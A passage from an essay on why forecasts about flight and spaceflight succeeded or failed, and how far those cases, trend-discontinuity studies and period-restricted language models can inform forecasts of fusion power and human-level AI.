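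Clarke's remedy was to follow technical trends boldly to their conclusion. He believed that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. This is hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on people not wanting it enough. His forecasts for 2001, made in about 1970, are a better test of boldness. He was right that people would read newspapers from all over the world on a screen at home and pay a flat rate for telephone calls, though he expected the home console within ten years. He also expected families to buy a month's dehydrated meals in one package within a couple of decades. His mix of right and wrong forecasts was much like that of the earlier enthusiasts.

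### Four other explanations

The table shows how well four other possible causes explain why nine forecasts failed wholly or partly. The entries are judgements, and another reader might change a few.

| Forecast | Treated one design as every design | Held a changing quantity fixed | Came from a distant field | Missed published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Conte, 1888: no flying machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
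| Newcomb, 1901–1906: no long-distance flight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chanute, 1903: few passengers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pickering, 1908: no mass travel across the Atlantic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Bickerton, 1926: no Moon rocket | No | No | No | Yes |
| Woolley, 1936: no interplanetary travel | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Campbell, 1941: a million tons for each pound | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
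| Cherwell, 1943: no large German rocket | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Hoyle, 1950: no chemical rocket to the Moon and back | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |

Assuming that the limits of one design applied to every design explains eight of the nine, but a high count was to be expected. Once somebody has built a machine, any argument that it was impossible must have overlooked at least one design. The explanation is useful only if a reader could have spotted the gap at the time, and in several cases a reader could. Even a newspaper summary of Newcomb's 1903 article, *The Prospects for Flying*, kept his condition that the builder enlarges the machine "without changing its model". Cherwell's case depended on solid fuel, and in 1943 Isaac Lubbock told the investigators that liquid fuel would work.

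Treating a changing quantity as fixed misled forecasters most about aeroplanes, because engines were getting lighter so quickly. With rockets, forecasters could also expect too much change. It was too cautious to assume that exhaust velocity would stay at 2 kilometres per second, but Tsiolkovsky hoped for fuels that chemistry could not supply. A forecaster therefore has to ask both whether a quantity is changing and what limit physics sets on it.

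Authority in a distant field explains the bad forecasts less well than it seems to, and a forecaster's fame probably did more to get a mistake remembered than to cause it. Six of the nine forecasts came from outsiders, but the people who were right were mostly outsiders too. Clarke thought astronomers had "an appalling record as prophets", yet Langley was an astronomer. Chanute built railways, Tsiolkovsky taught school and the Wrights sold bicycles. Alwyn Crow worked as closely with rockets as anyone in Britain, and his experience with cordite misled him. Wise likewise found that knowledge of the particular subject did not make forecasts more accurate.

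By March 1904, Newcomb could have read that the Wrights had flown, though not how, so missing the latest results does not fully excuse him. The Wrights published very little before 1908, but Chanute reported their success to the American Association for the Advancement of Science thirteen days after it happened, and The Popular Science Monthly printed his paper that March. Chanute had to say that the brothers were "not yet ready" to explain their machine.

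Newcomb wrote his two main essays before the Wrights flew under power, and most of what he overlooked was public. *Prof. Langley's Flying Machine* (Belfiore, 2005) quotes a July 1896 magazine report that the daily press had recently carried accounts of a very successful trial of Langley's model. Newcomb knew about Langley's work, but he ignored the thousands of safe landings that glider pilots had made. Secrecy is a fair excuse only for the 1906 reprint and for Cherwell, whose subject was a secret weapon. Having the latest results also did not guarantee a good forecast. In August 1901, Wilbur Wright knew his own results better than anyone, and he still misjudged how long flight would take.

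### Three matched pairs

Newcomb and Chanute both accepted the square-cube law, but Chanute also saw how to get around it, at least for a small machine. He told his audience in 1903 that a design for a model may not suit a large machine, "just as the design for a bridge of ten feet opening" does not suit a span of a hundred. He also worked from the weights of real engines, which Newcomb's essays never give.

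The most telling comparison is between two of Chanute's own forecasts. He correctly predicted that people would fly when he applied the law with up-to-date measurements, but he was wrong about how many people an aeroplane would carry when he applied the law without allowing for further improvement. This suggests that his method mattered more than his character or profession.

P. E. Cleator thought the success of the aeroplane counted in favour of rockets, but Woolley disagreed. Newcomb had made Woolley's point in 1901, when he warned that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" was not a sound inference. Both sceptics were right about the logic, because someone arguing for perpetual motion could cite the aeroplane just as easily.

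Cleator was right about the Moon because he relied on the evidence in the rest of his book, which described the German and American experiments and plans for multistage rockets. Woolley was wrong because he judged every rocket by one enormous ship to Venus. He could at least have learned to avoid that from the analogy with flight, since Newcomb had made the same mistake.

Campbell and Hermann Oberth used the same rocket equation, and both chose unfavourable figures. This strengthened Oberth's argument that a rocket could reach space, because his calculations worked even with those figures. It ruined Campbell's case for impossibility, because a better flight plan would have made the rocket far lighter. Assuming the worst can help a forecaster show that something is possible, but a claim that it is impossible has to hold even under the best assumptions.

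Campbell claimed less than his figure suggests. He began with a newspaper's remark that a flight to the Moon seemed less remote than television had a hundred years earlier, and concluded only that this was "over-optimistic". He added that it is always dangerous to make a negative prediction. In 1962 Clarke corrected the weight to about a ton for each pound of cargo. Apollo needed less than a third of that, counting the capsule as the cargo.

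### Cranks and comic strips

Flying machines had a bad reputation long before Newcomb wrote. Ptak (2021) reprints parts of an 1848 article that called flying machines and perpetual motions "very old and unfortunate acquaintances" and noted that new machines still came out every few months. Maxim recalled that when he began his experiments, people generally did not believe that a large machine could ever lift itself. The reputation was partly deserved, since a scientist who ignored every proposal for a powered flying machine before 1890 would have missed nothing that could carry a person on a useful flight. Ignoring cranks saves time when their claims take a lot of work to check, but it became a worse policy after Langley's model flew in 1896 and anyone could read about it.

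With rockets, the embarrassment came largely from fiction. Carter suggests that centuries of fantastic Moon stories may have delayed public acceptance of real proposals, and there is plenty of evidence that the association embarrassed people:

- Winter writes that most scientists were ashamed to speculate about space travel, because it might damage their reputations among their peers.
- The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a rocket research centre in California, recalls in its own history that people knew rockets from film serials and comic strips, and that its founders risked their reputations in 1936.
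- It never worked on jet engines. Hiller Aviation Museum's *Thunderbird* explains that "jet" sounded more respectable than "rocket" and was likelier to attract grants.
- When the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán and his colleagues set up a company to sell rockets, he first thought of calling it Superpower, but that sounded too much like Superman, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

The attitude lasted into the 1950s. Pharos (1956), a columnist in The Spectator, wanted to give Woolley a medal for his "utter bilge" remark and complained about grown men indulging their fantasies "in solemn books and speeches".

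Some evidence, however, suggests that embarrassment did not delay rocketry. In 1928 Scientific American showed an article called "Can We Go To Mars?" to several laymen, who voted against printing it, and then to several physicists, who were in favour. If fear for their reputations had been the main cause of disbelief, the physicists should have been more reluctant than the laymen. Carter also notes that Peter Van Dresser, who had hinted at the fiction theory in 1935, concluded three years later that rockets did not fly for lack of money. The German army paid for rockets even though Germany had its own space novels and films.

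Fiction also brought people into the field. Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Oberth all said Jules Verne had influenced them. A 1934 article on the leading "Men of Space" included five officers of rocket societies who also wrote for the American pulp magazines. Science fiction readers and writers disagreed about whether spaceflight would happen. *Novae Terrae*, a 1930s fan magazine, reported that one author expected a man on the Moon as early as 1942, while the staff of *Amazing Stories* thought spaceflight would never come.

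Bickerton and Newcomb each went wrong at a particular step in the argument. Bickerton assumed that the fuel had to escape along with the rocket, and Newcomb left out the speed. Ridicule doesn't explain these errors, though it can explain why many scientists kept quiet and why a newspaper felt safe mocking Goddard. At most, a field's low standing may explain why so few people checked those steps.

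### Where the better methods stopped working

Most of the people who argued well that flight or spaceflight was feasible split the machine into parts, found a measured figure for each part where they could, and said which part limited the others. Chanute did this for the aeroplane, and Goddard did much of it for the rocket.

A good forecast required both identifying the main obstacle and measuring carefully. Maxim and Langley measured carefully but put most of their effort into power after it had stopped being the main obstacle. Practical Mechanics' *Beyond the Gravity Field* (1939) named power as the first problem of spaceflight and liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen as the probable answer. This was an excellent diagnosis, but the article was not based on any measurements by the magazine, and a builder who trusted its mistaken escape velocity would have made the rocket far too small.

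Even when forecasters did all this well, it did not give them a date, because a list of unsolved problems does not show how long they will take to solve. Goddard spent the rest of his life on the "preliminary experiments" that he thought remained in 1919. Such a list also leaves out problems that appear only when the parts work together, such as the spin that the Wrights' fixed tail caused in 1902.

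A measured rate of progress helps more. In 1950 Willy Ley suggested that somebody might reach the Moon in 1975 if rockets kept improving as they had over the previous twenty-five years, and his date was only six years too late. But the German army's spending had contributed to that earlier progress, and Ley could not know who would pay for further improvements.

Forecasts of how the machines would be used failed for a related reason, because use depends on things like the price of a ticket and the value of saving a day, which can't be learned by studying the machine. Chanute could estimate from his measurements roughly how fast an aeroplane would go, but not what passengers would pay to go faster. His safest forecast in 1903 was that flying machines would probably develop uses "which have not yet been thought of".

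Woolley's 1956 remark shows that a forecaster could reason well and still be wrong. Dworetsky, an astronomer at University College London, wrote in a 2004 letter that Woolley knew about the plans to launch small satellites. Woolley was talking about trips to the Moon, and he said that one "would cost as much as a major war". The Korean War had cost the United States about $30 billion, and Apollo cost about $25 billion in dollars worth somewhat less. His estimate was therefore far better than the British Interplanetary Society's, but he wrongly assumed that no government would pay.

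## Can these cases guide forecasts of other transformative technologies?

Forecasters often start by looking at how a set of similar past technologies, called a reference class, turned out. The share that succeeded gives them a starting estimate, which they can then raise or lower based on the details of the new case.

People study flight and spaceflight because both succeeded, so these cases can't show how often machines that experts doubt eventually work. Suppose inventors propose 100 machines and ten eventually work. Experts doubt eight of those ten and 88 of the other ninety. A historian who studies only the machines that worked will find that experts doubted 80 per cent of them. But experts doubted 96 machines in all, and only eight of those, or about 8 per cent, worked. A forecaster needs this second figure to decide how much weight an expert's doubt deserves.

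The two cases are still useful, because one working aeroplane refutes the rule that a machine must be impossible if eminent scientists say so. They also show how arguments against a machine tend to go wrong, such as by treating the limits of one design as the limits of all designs. Anyone can check a new argument for that mistake without knowing how often sceptics are right.

A forecaster also has to choose which class of technologies to use for comparison. They could group artificial intelligence (AI) with machines that reproduce an ability found in nature, like the aeroplane, or with technologies that enthusiasts have promised for decades, like fusion power. The two classes give very different starting estimates.

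### Three technologies that disappointed

Fusion power would use the reaction that heats the Sun, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in Geneva that scientists would learn to control this reaction within twenty years. In December 2022, sixty-seven years after Bhabha's forecast, an experiment at a Californian laboratory became the first to get more energy out of the fuel than it put in. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel capsule, which released 3.15, but they drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, was due to start in 2016, but its 2024 schedule moved the start of research to 2034. At the end of 2026 no power station was selling fusion electricity.

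Supersonic airliners worked, but hardly any airlines bought them. American officials in the 1960s expected airlines to need about 500 by 1990. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, began carrying passengers in 1976, but only fourteen entered airline service. They burned a lot of fuel, and their sonic boom kept them from flying at full speed over most land. No airline has carried passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. An American company, Boom, flew a small supersonic test aircraft in January 2025 and hopes to follow it with an airliner.

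The family aeroplane also worked, but sales fell far short of the 1945 forecasts because it was expensive, took skill to fly and had too few places to land. Developers of electric air taxis now mostly plan to sell rides with a trained pilot, which avoids some of those problems.

Believers in fusion power, supersonic aircraft and family aircraft were right that the reaction or the machine was physically possible. Bhabha was wrong about when fusion power would arrive, and the forecasters of supersonic and family aircraft were wrong about how widely they would be used. Flight and spaceflight are not a random sample of technologies, and neither are these three cases, which people remember because they disappointed.

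### Wilbur Wright and the missing fire alarm

Wilbur Wright's forecast that flight was fifty years away has become a standard example in arguments about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI, emphasized it in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence means a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Yudkowsky argued against waiting for a clear sign that such a machine is near before working on its safety.

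The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students reacted 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave. He expects no equivalent for AI, because people will always be able to dispute what the signs mean.

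He argues from history that even the people closest to a breakthrough misjudge it. Wright made his gloomy forecast two years before he flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Outsiders should do even worse, because the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and outsiders know less.

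The two examples are weaker evidence than they seem. A well-calibrated person who is 90 per cent sure should be wrong one time in ten, so a single miss doesn't show that Fermi was overconfident. Wright spoke at the end of a discouraging season, and within weeks he was telling engineers that balance and steering were the one serious difficulty left. Yudkowsky also chose both cases because the breakthrough came soon afterwards. He concedes that people also said flight was decades away when it was. But he claims that both situations feel the same to the forecaster, so the words "fifty years" carry little information.

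A reader commenting on the essay gave the example of a twenty-sided die. Someone rolling until a 1 comes up should expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. Similarly, if an invention depends on one insight that is equally likely to come in any year, a forecast of twenty years can be reasonable even a year before the invention. Working out how to control an aeroplane was somewhat like this, but reducing engine weight was not, because anyone could see engines getting lighter.

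Yudkowsky overstates how hard the signs were to read, at least for flight, when he writes that people at the time did not know which events were signs. Octave Chanute knew in 1894 that engines had become light enough to make a start and that equilibrium was the main problem left. But Chanute couldn't tell from this when flight would come, so the history supports Yudkowsky much better on dates than on feasibility. Yudkowsky's view that contemporaries miss important events has some wider support. *Predicting history* (Risi et al., 2019) applied machine-learning models to large digitised archives and concluded that many events later regarded as historic attract little attention when they happen. The Wrights' 1903 flights also attracted little attention at the time.

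The essay also offers a test of a forecaster's knowledge. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One named a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences where a reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. At the time, systems scored between 50 and 70 per cent, and they passed 90 per cent in 2019. The forecast was right, but only by about a year. It was much better than Chanute's "no very distant day" because it named an event and a deadline.

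### Engines, muscles and brains

Flight can also suggest that an invention will arrive soon after one measurable quantity passes a threshold. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, imagined two forecasters, Shorty and Longs, arguing about flying machines in the late nineteenth century and about AI today:

1. Shorty says that the key quantity for flight is an engine's power for its weight. Once engines match a bird's muscles, a flying machine should take only a few more years.
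2. Longs replies that birds soar and steer in ways nobody understands, and that evolution took ages to produce them.
3. For AI, Shorty says that the key quantities are the size of an artificial neural network and how long it trains. Once they match a human brain and a human lifetime, human-level AI should follow within a few years.
4. Longs replies that brains learn from less data and work in ways nobody understands.

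Kokotajlo and an assistant collected figures for early engines and found that flight came at about the time engines matched bird muscle. He concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

Chanute's figures broadly support this, though the date of the match depends on which of his figures for birds is used. The lightest engines passed his figure for ordinary flight, 20 pounds per horsepower, between 1890 and 1894, and his figure for take-off, 5 or 6 pounds per horsepower, by 1903. The match therefore came between zero and thirteen years before the first flight, which is close enough to forecast the flight to within a decade or so, but not to the year.

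Kokotajlo also argues that extra power makes a design problem easier, because a crude machine can then succeed. In November 1906, three years after the Wrights first flew, Alberto Santos-Dumont used a powerful engine to fly an awkward and much less efficient aeroplane about 220 metres near Paris. It weighed roughly 660 pounds and had 50 horsepower, so each horsepower carried only about 13 pounds, compared with 62.5 in the Wright Flyer. But Maxim's machine of 1894 also had far more power for its weight than the Flyer, and it crashed. French pilots still turned clumsily until Wilbur Wright showed them how in 1908, so insight mattered more for useful flight than for a short hop.

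The essay mainly criticizes the argument that human-level AI must be far away because brains do things that machines can't. Kokotajlo replies that evolution produces intricate, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work. The *New York Times* made the same mistake in 1903, when it used the time birds took to evolve to estimate when the aeroplane would arrive. Such an argument is sound only if it shows both that the missing ability is necessary and that builders won't find it soon.

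Both conditions can hold. Flight turned out not to require the efficiency that Joseph Le Conte admired in birds, but it did require equilibrium, and builders who neglected equilibrium failed. Kokotajlo sketches a better argument of this kind, that an AI that needs far more experience than a person might never learn to run a company because the business would change before it had learned enough. He finds this argument good but is not convinced.

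More recent writing still divides along these lines. Simple Heart's *Why Brains Beat AI*, a reply to Kokotajlo's later forecast that leading laboratories might set off a dangerous cascade by 2027, says brains keep an edge in complexity, plasticity and social learning. By Kokotajlo's test, that edge matters only if a machine needs those qualities to have the effects people fear. On the other side, the forum post *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* favours the view that AI is more like a brain than an algorithm, as a plane is more like a bird than a blimp. The Wrights did learn from birds, but Le Conte's mistake showed that resemblance is a poor guide to a machine's limits.

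The Wright brothers also appear in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The computer scientist Aaronson, in a blog post named after the book, says it uses cases from the Wrights to the Chernobyl accident as lessons about human attitudes. Such cases can show that people have been caught unprepared before, but not how likely a particular machine is to be built or do harm.

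Kokotajlo himself calls the aeroplane weak evidence about AI and asks whether it was typical of attempts to copy nature. The history of fusion is a reason to think it may not have been. Fusion physicists can also track a single measure, the product of the fuel's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. Experiments raised that product roughly ten-thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, but no power station followed within a few years.

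### Sudden jumps in steady trends

Whether AI will advance smoothly or in a leap matters to people preparing for it, so the research group AI Impacts looked for leaps in the history of other technologies. It extended each past trend and counted how many years ahead of the trend a new record was. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that ten events across 37 trends were more than a century ahead and clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. They include the first non-stop Atlantic flight, the first intercontinental missile and the Paris Gun, a German First World War cannon that fired shells 25 miles high.

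The table adds some smaller jumps from the group's separate studies: *Historic trends in altitude* (2020), *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* and *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022).

| Event | What the trend measured | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
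| V-2 rocket, 1942 | Height of a man-made object | 120 |
| Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, 1956 | Aircraft speed record | 19 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yuri Gagarin's flight, 1961 | Height reached by a person | 23 |

The Wrights' first flight is missing because it set no remarkable record for speed or height. The Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles per hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. Grace calculates that if the Flyer could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

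Aeroplanes then improved fairly steadily in speed and range, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles, the shortest useful crossing. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, the record crossing speed rose about fourfold because it reflected sixteen years of gradual progress at once. In aircraft speed records, the group found only one jump of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976.

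The missile's jump was even more predictable, because a missile that coasts most of the way has to be fast to go far. Over flat ground and without air resistance, an object thrown at 45 degrees travels a distance of v²/g, where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration of gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it needs a launch speed of about 5 kilometres per second, which gives a speed over the ground of nearly 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft on the route in 1945 flew at 288 knots. Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds rise could have forecast that the first missile to cross the ocean would far exceed the record. The formula gives the size of the jump but not its date, which Vannevar Bush got wrong.

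Gradual progress in a machine can suddenly change what people can use it for once it crosses a threshold. The early forecasters of passenger flight missed such thresholds in price and range. An AI system might similarly improve for years at a job and become useful only when it makes few enough mistakes to work without supervision.

The study is a weaker guide to how often jumps happen. About a third of the trends contained a large, clear jump, but the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to have one, so Grace treats that figure as an upper limit. On average, each trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large jump in any year, or about 5 per cent over fifty years.

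The size of a jump also depends on what trend the researcher assumes came before it. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing by a constant amount or a constant percentage each year. It was only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth had been accelerating so quickly that size would become infinite at a finite date, as the data for warships suggest. Apollo 8 took people a thousand times higher than Gagarin had gone, yet AI Impacts counts this as a jump of only five years.

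Only two of the trends concerned AI, one for chess and one for recognising images, and neither had a substantial jump. Grace warns that two is not many, and both came before the large language models that now dominate the field. The most useful finding for a forecaster may be that, of the fifteen trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, fourteen had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. Aircraft speed records, for example, rose by an average of 16 miles per hour a year before the Fairey Delta 2 and by 129 a year from then until 1965. A forecaster who sees a jump should therefore be slower to assume that the old trend will resume, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

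### How alike are the cases?

A comparison with flight is more convincing if the new technology shares the features that made flight possible to forecast. The table compares the aeroplane with a crewed Moon rocket, fusion power and human-level AI.

| | Aeroplane | Moon rocket | Fusion power | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural example | Birds | None | The Sun | The human brain |
| Measurable bottleneck | Engine weight, but not control | Exhaust velocity and mass ratio | Density, temperature and time | Computing power, perhaps |
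| Clear test of success | Fairly clear | Very clear | Clear | Disputed |
| Theory to guide builders | Partial, with wrong numbers | Nearly complete by 1903 | Strong for the basic reaction | Measured trends, with limited theory |

A natural example is most useful for forecasting when it does nearly what the machine has to do. Large birds showed that something heavy could fly at a useful speed. The Sun is a less helpful example for fusion reactors, because its own gravity holds it together and its core releases only about 300 watts per cubic metre, while a reactor has to work without that gravity and release energy far faster. The brain is good evidence that human-level AI is feasible, because it shows that matter can think, but it doesn't show that any particular way of building such an AI will work. A technology can also be feasible without a natural example, as the Moon rocket was.

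The obvious quantity to measure for AI is the computing power used in training. But developers also improve their methods and data, so a system can get better without more computing power. Control was the second bottleneck for flight, and nobody had a figure for it. AI may also have a bottleneck that nobody has a figure for, and people disagree about what it would be.

Knowing the theory behind a machine helps forecasters judge whether it can be built more than when it will be. Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation in 1903, sixty-six years before Apollo 11. The Wrights flew that same year, although much of the aerodynamic data they had started with was wrong. AI is closer to the aeroplane than to the rocket. Its builders know from experience that larger networks usually do better, but they can't predict from theory when one will be able to do a particular job.

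The comparison with AI is weakest in how it defines success. A hop and a practical flight were two years apart, so it made little difference which one a forecast of flight referred to. The wording of a question about AI can move the forecast date by most of a century. Yudkowsky describes a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented work at two machine-learning conferences. Those asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave even odds of it within 121 years. A randomly chosen group, asked about every task instead, gave even odds within 44 years. Yudkowsky thinks the researchers were producing answers because somebody had asked for them. Commenters on his essay suggest instead that the first group had just given dates for several single occupations and then felt bound to give a later date for all occupations. Under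 either explanation, neither number can be a considered forecast of when human-level AI will arrive.

Disputes about AI mix the same three kinds of forecast that disputes about flight did. *Why Brains Beat AI* argues that progress "might not be as fast or scary" as many think. "Fast" is about a date and "scary" is about what the machine will do, and neither is a claim that the machine is impossible. Someone could be right about the date and wrong about what the machine will do, or the reverse.

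### Models that have read only old books

Researchers have begun training language models only on text from before a chosen year, which could help show what an unprejudiced engineer of 1900 would have forecast about aeroplanes. An ordinary model is unsuitable because its training data covers what happened later. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), prompting it with an earlier cut-off doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally linked to the question.

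Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a language model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. They then measured the surprise, in bits, of descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from before and after that date. Surprise is the number of times one must halve 1 to reach the probability the model assigns to a text, so a description with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of ten bits. Dividing by the length of the text makes short and long descriptions comparable. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

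*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick et al., 2026) reports a similar rise for a model trained on text up to 1913 and tested on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A modern model did not show this rise, presumably because its training text covered all of the events.

The curve reflects more than how foreseeable each decade was, because surprise also depends on how much a model has read about a period and on the style of the text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tests a model of classical Chinese, cautions that its measure reflects how much of a year's record was in the training text. Surprise rose for some models of older text even when their training text did not stop at 1840. Luo and colleagues show the effect of style with a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. When they rewrote the scenes in the prose of the 1800s, their model's score rose from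 36 to 40 per cent, while a modern model's fell from 66 to 54. Talkie's surprise at a 1960s event may therefore be partly due to the modern style of the description.

Keeping later knowledge out of a model is also difficult. Some details of the Second World War and the United Nations leaked into Talkie. Luo and colleagues traced one of their model's leaks, about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a periodical that a library had catalogued under the year of its first volume. Leaks were rare in their tests, but a single one could make a model seem to have forecast something that was in its training data.

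The models also retain little of their training text, which makes their forecasts hard to interpret. On events before its cut-off, the best version of talkie gave the right year and a correct explanation 34.5 per cent of the time, and the best version of the 1913 model did so only 6.2 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that when someone asked talkie about 2026, it described steamships linking London and New York in ten days. An informed person in 1930 would have known that liners already crossed the Atlantic in about half that time and that Alcock and Brown had flown it in 16 hours.

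Talkie's answer about the Moon was no better. *Will man ever fly around a moon?* (brontosaurusrex, 2026), posted online, records a single chat in which talkie replied that "No one anticipates the possibility" and called the question purely speculative. By 1930, Oberth, Esnault-Pelterie and many members of the German rocket society had anticipated the possibility in print or in public. The answer probably reflected a common tone of the time rather than the best arguments.

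Levine and colleagues describe two better tests. One is whether a model can arrive at inventions made after its cut-off, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. The other, from DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. They report no results for either. Luo and colleagues list forecasting from old text as a possible use of their model.

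Patents give a more encouraging result. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues, 2026) treated each technology's official patent category as a word and trained a model on the language around it. When two categories began to appear in similar contexts, inventors were more likely to later combine them for the first time. This signal, which came from a shift across thousands of patents rather than from any one inventor, sometimes appeared decades before the combination. A light petrol engine on a glider was a new combination of this kind. But a first combination can be useless, so the method does not forecast whether a machine will work well or what people will pay for it.

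Even someone who had read and understood everything published by the end of 1902 would have lacked the most important evidence about the aeroplane. The Wrights had by then measured their own wings and learned to control a glider about all three axes, but most of the details were in their notebooks and private letters.
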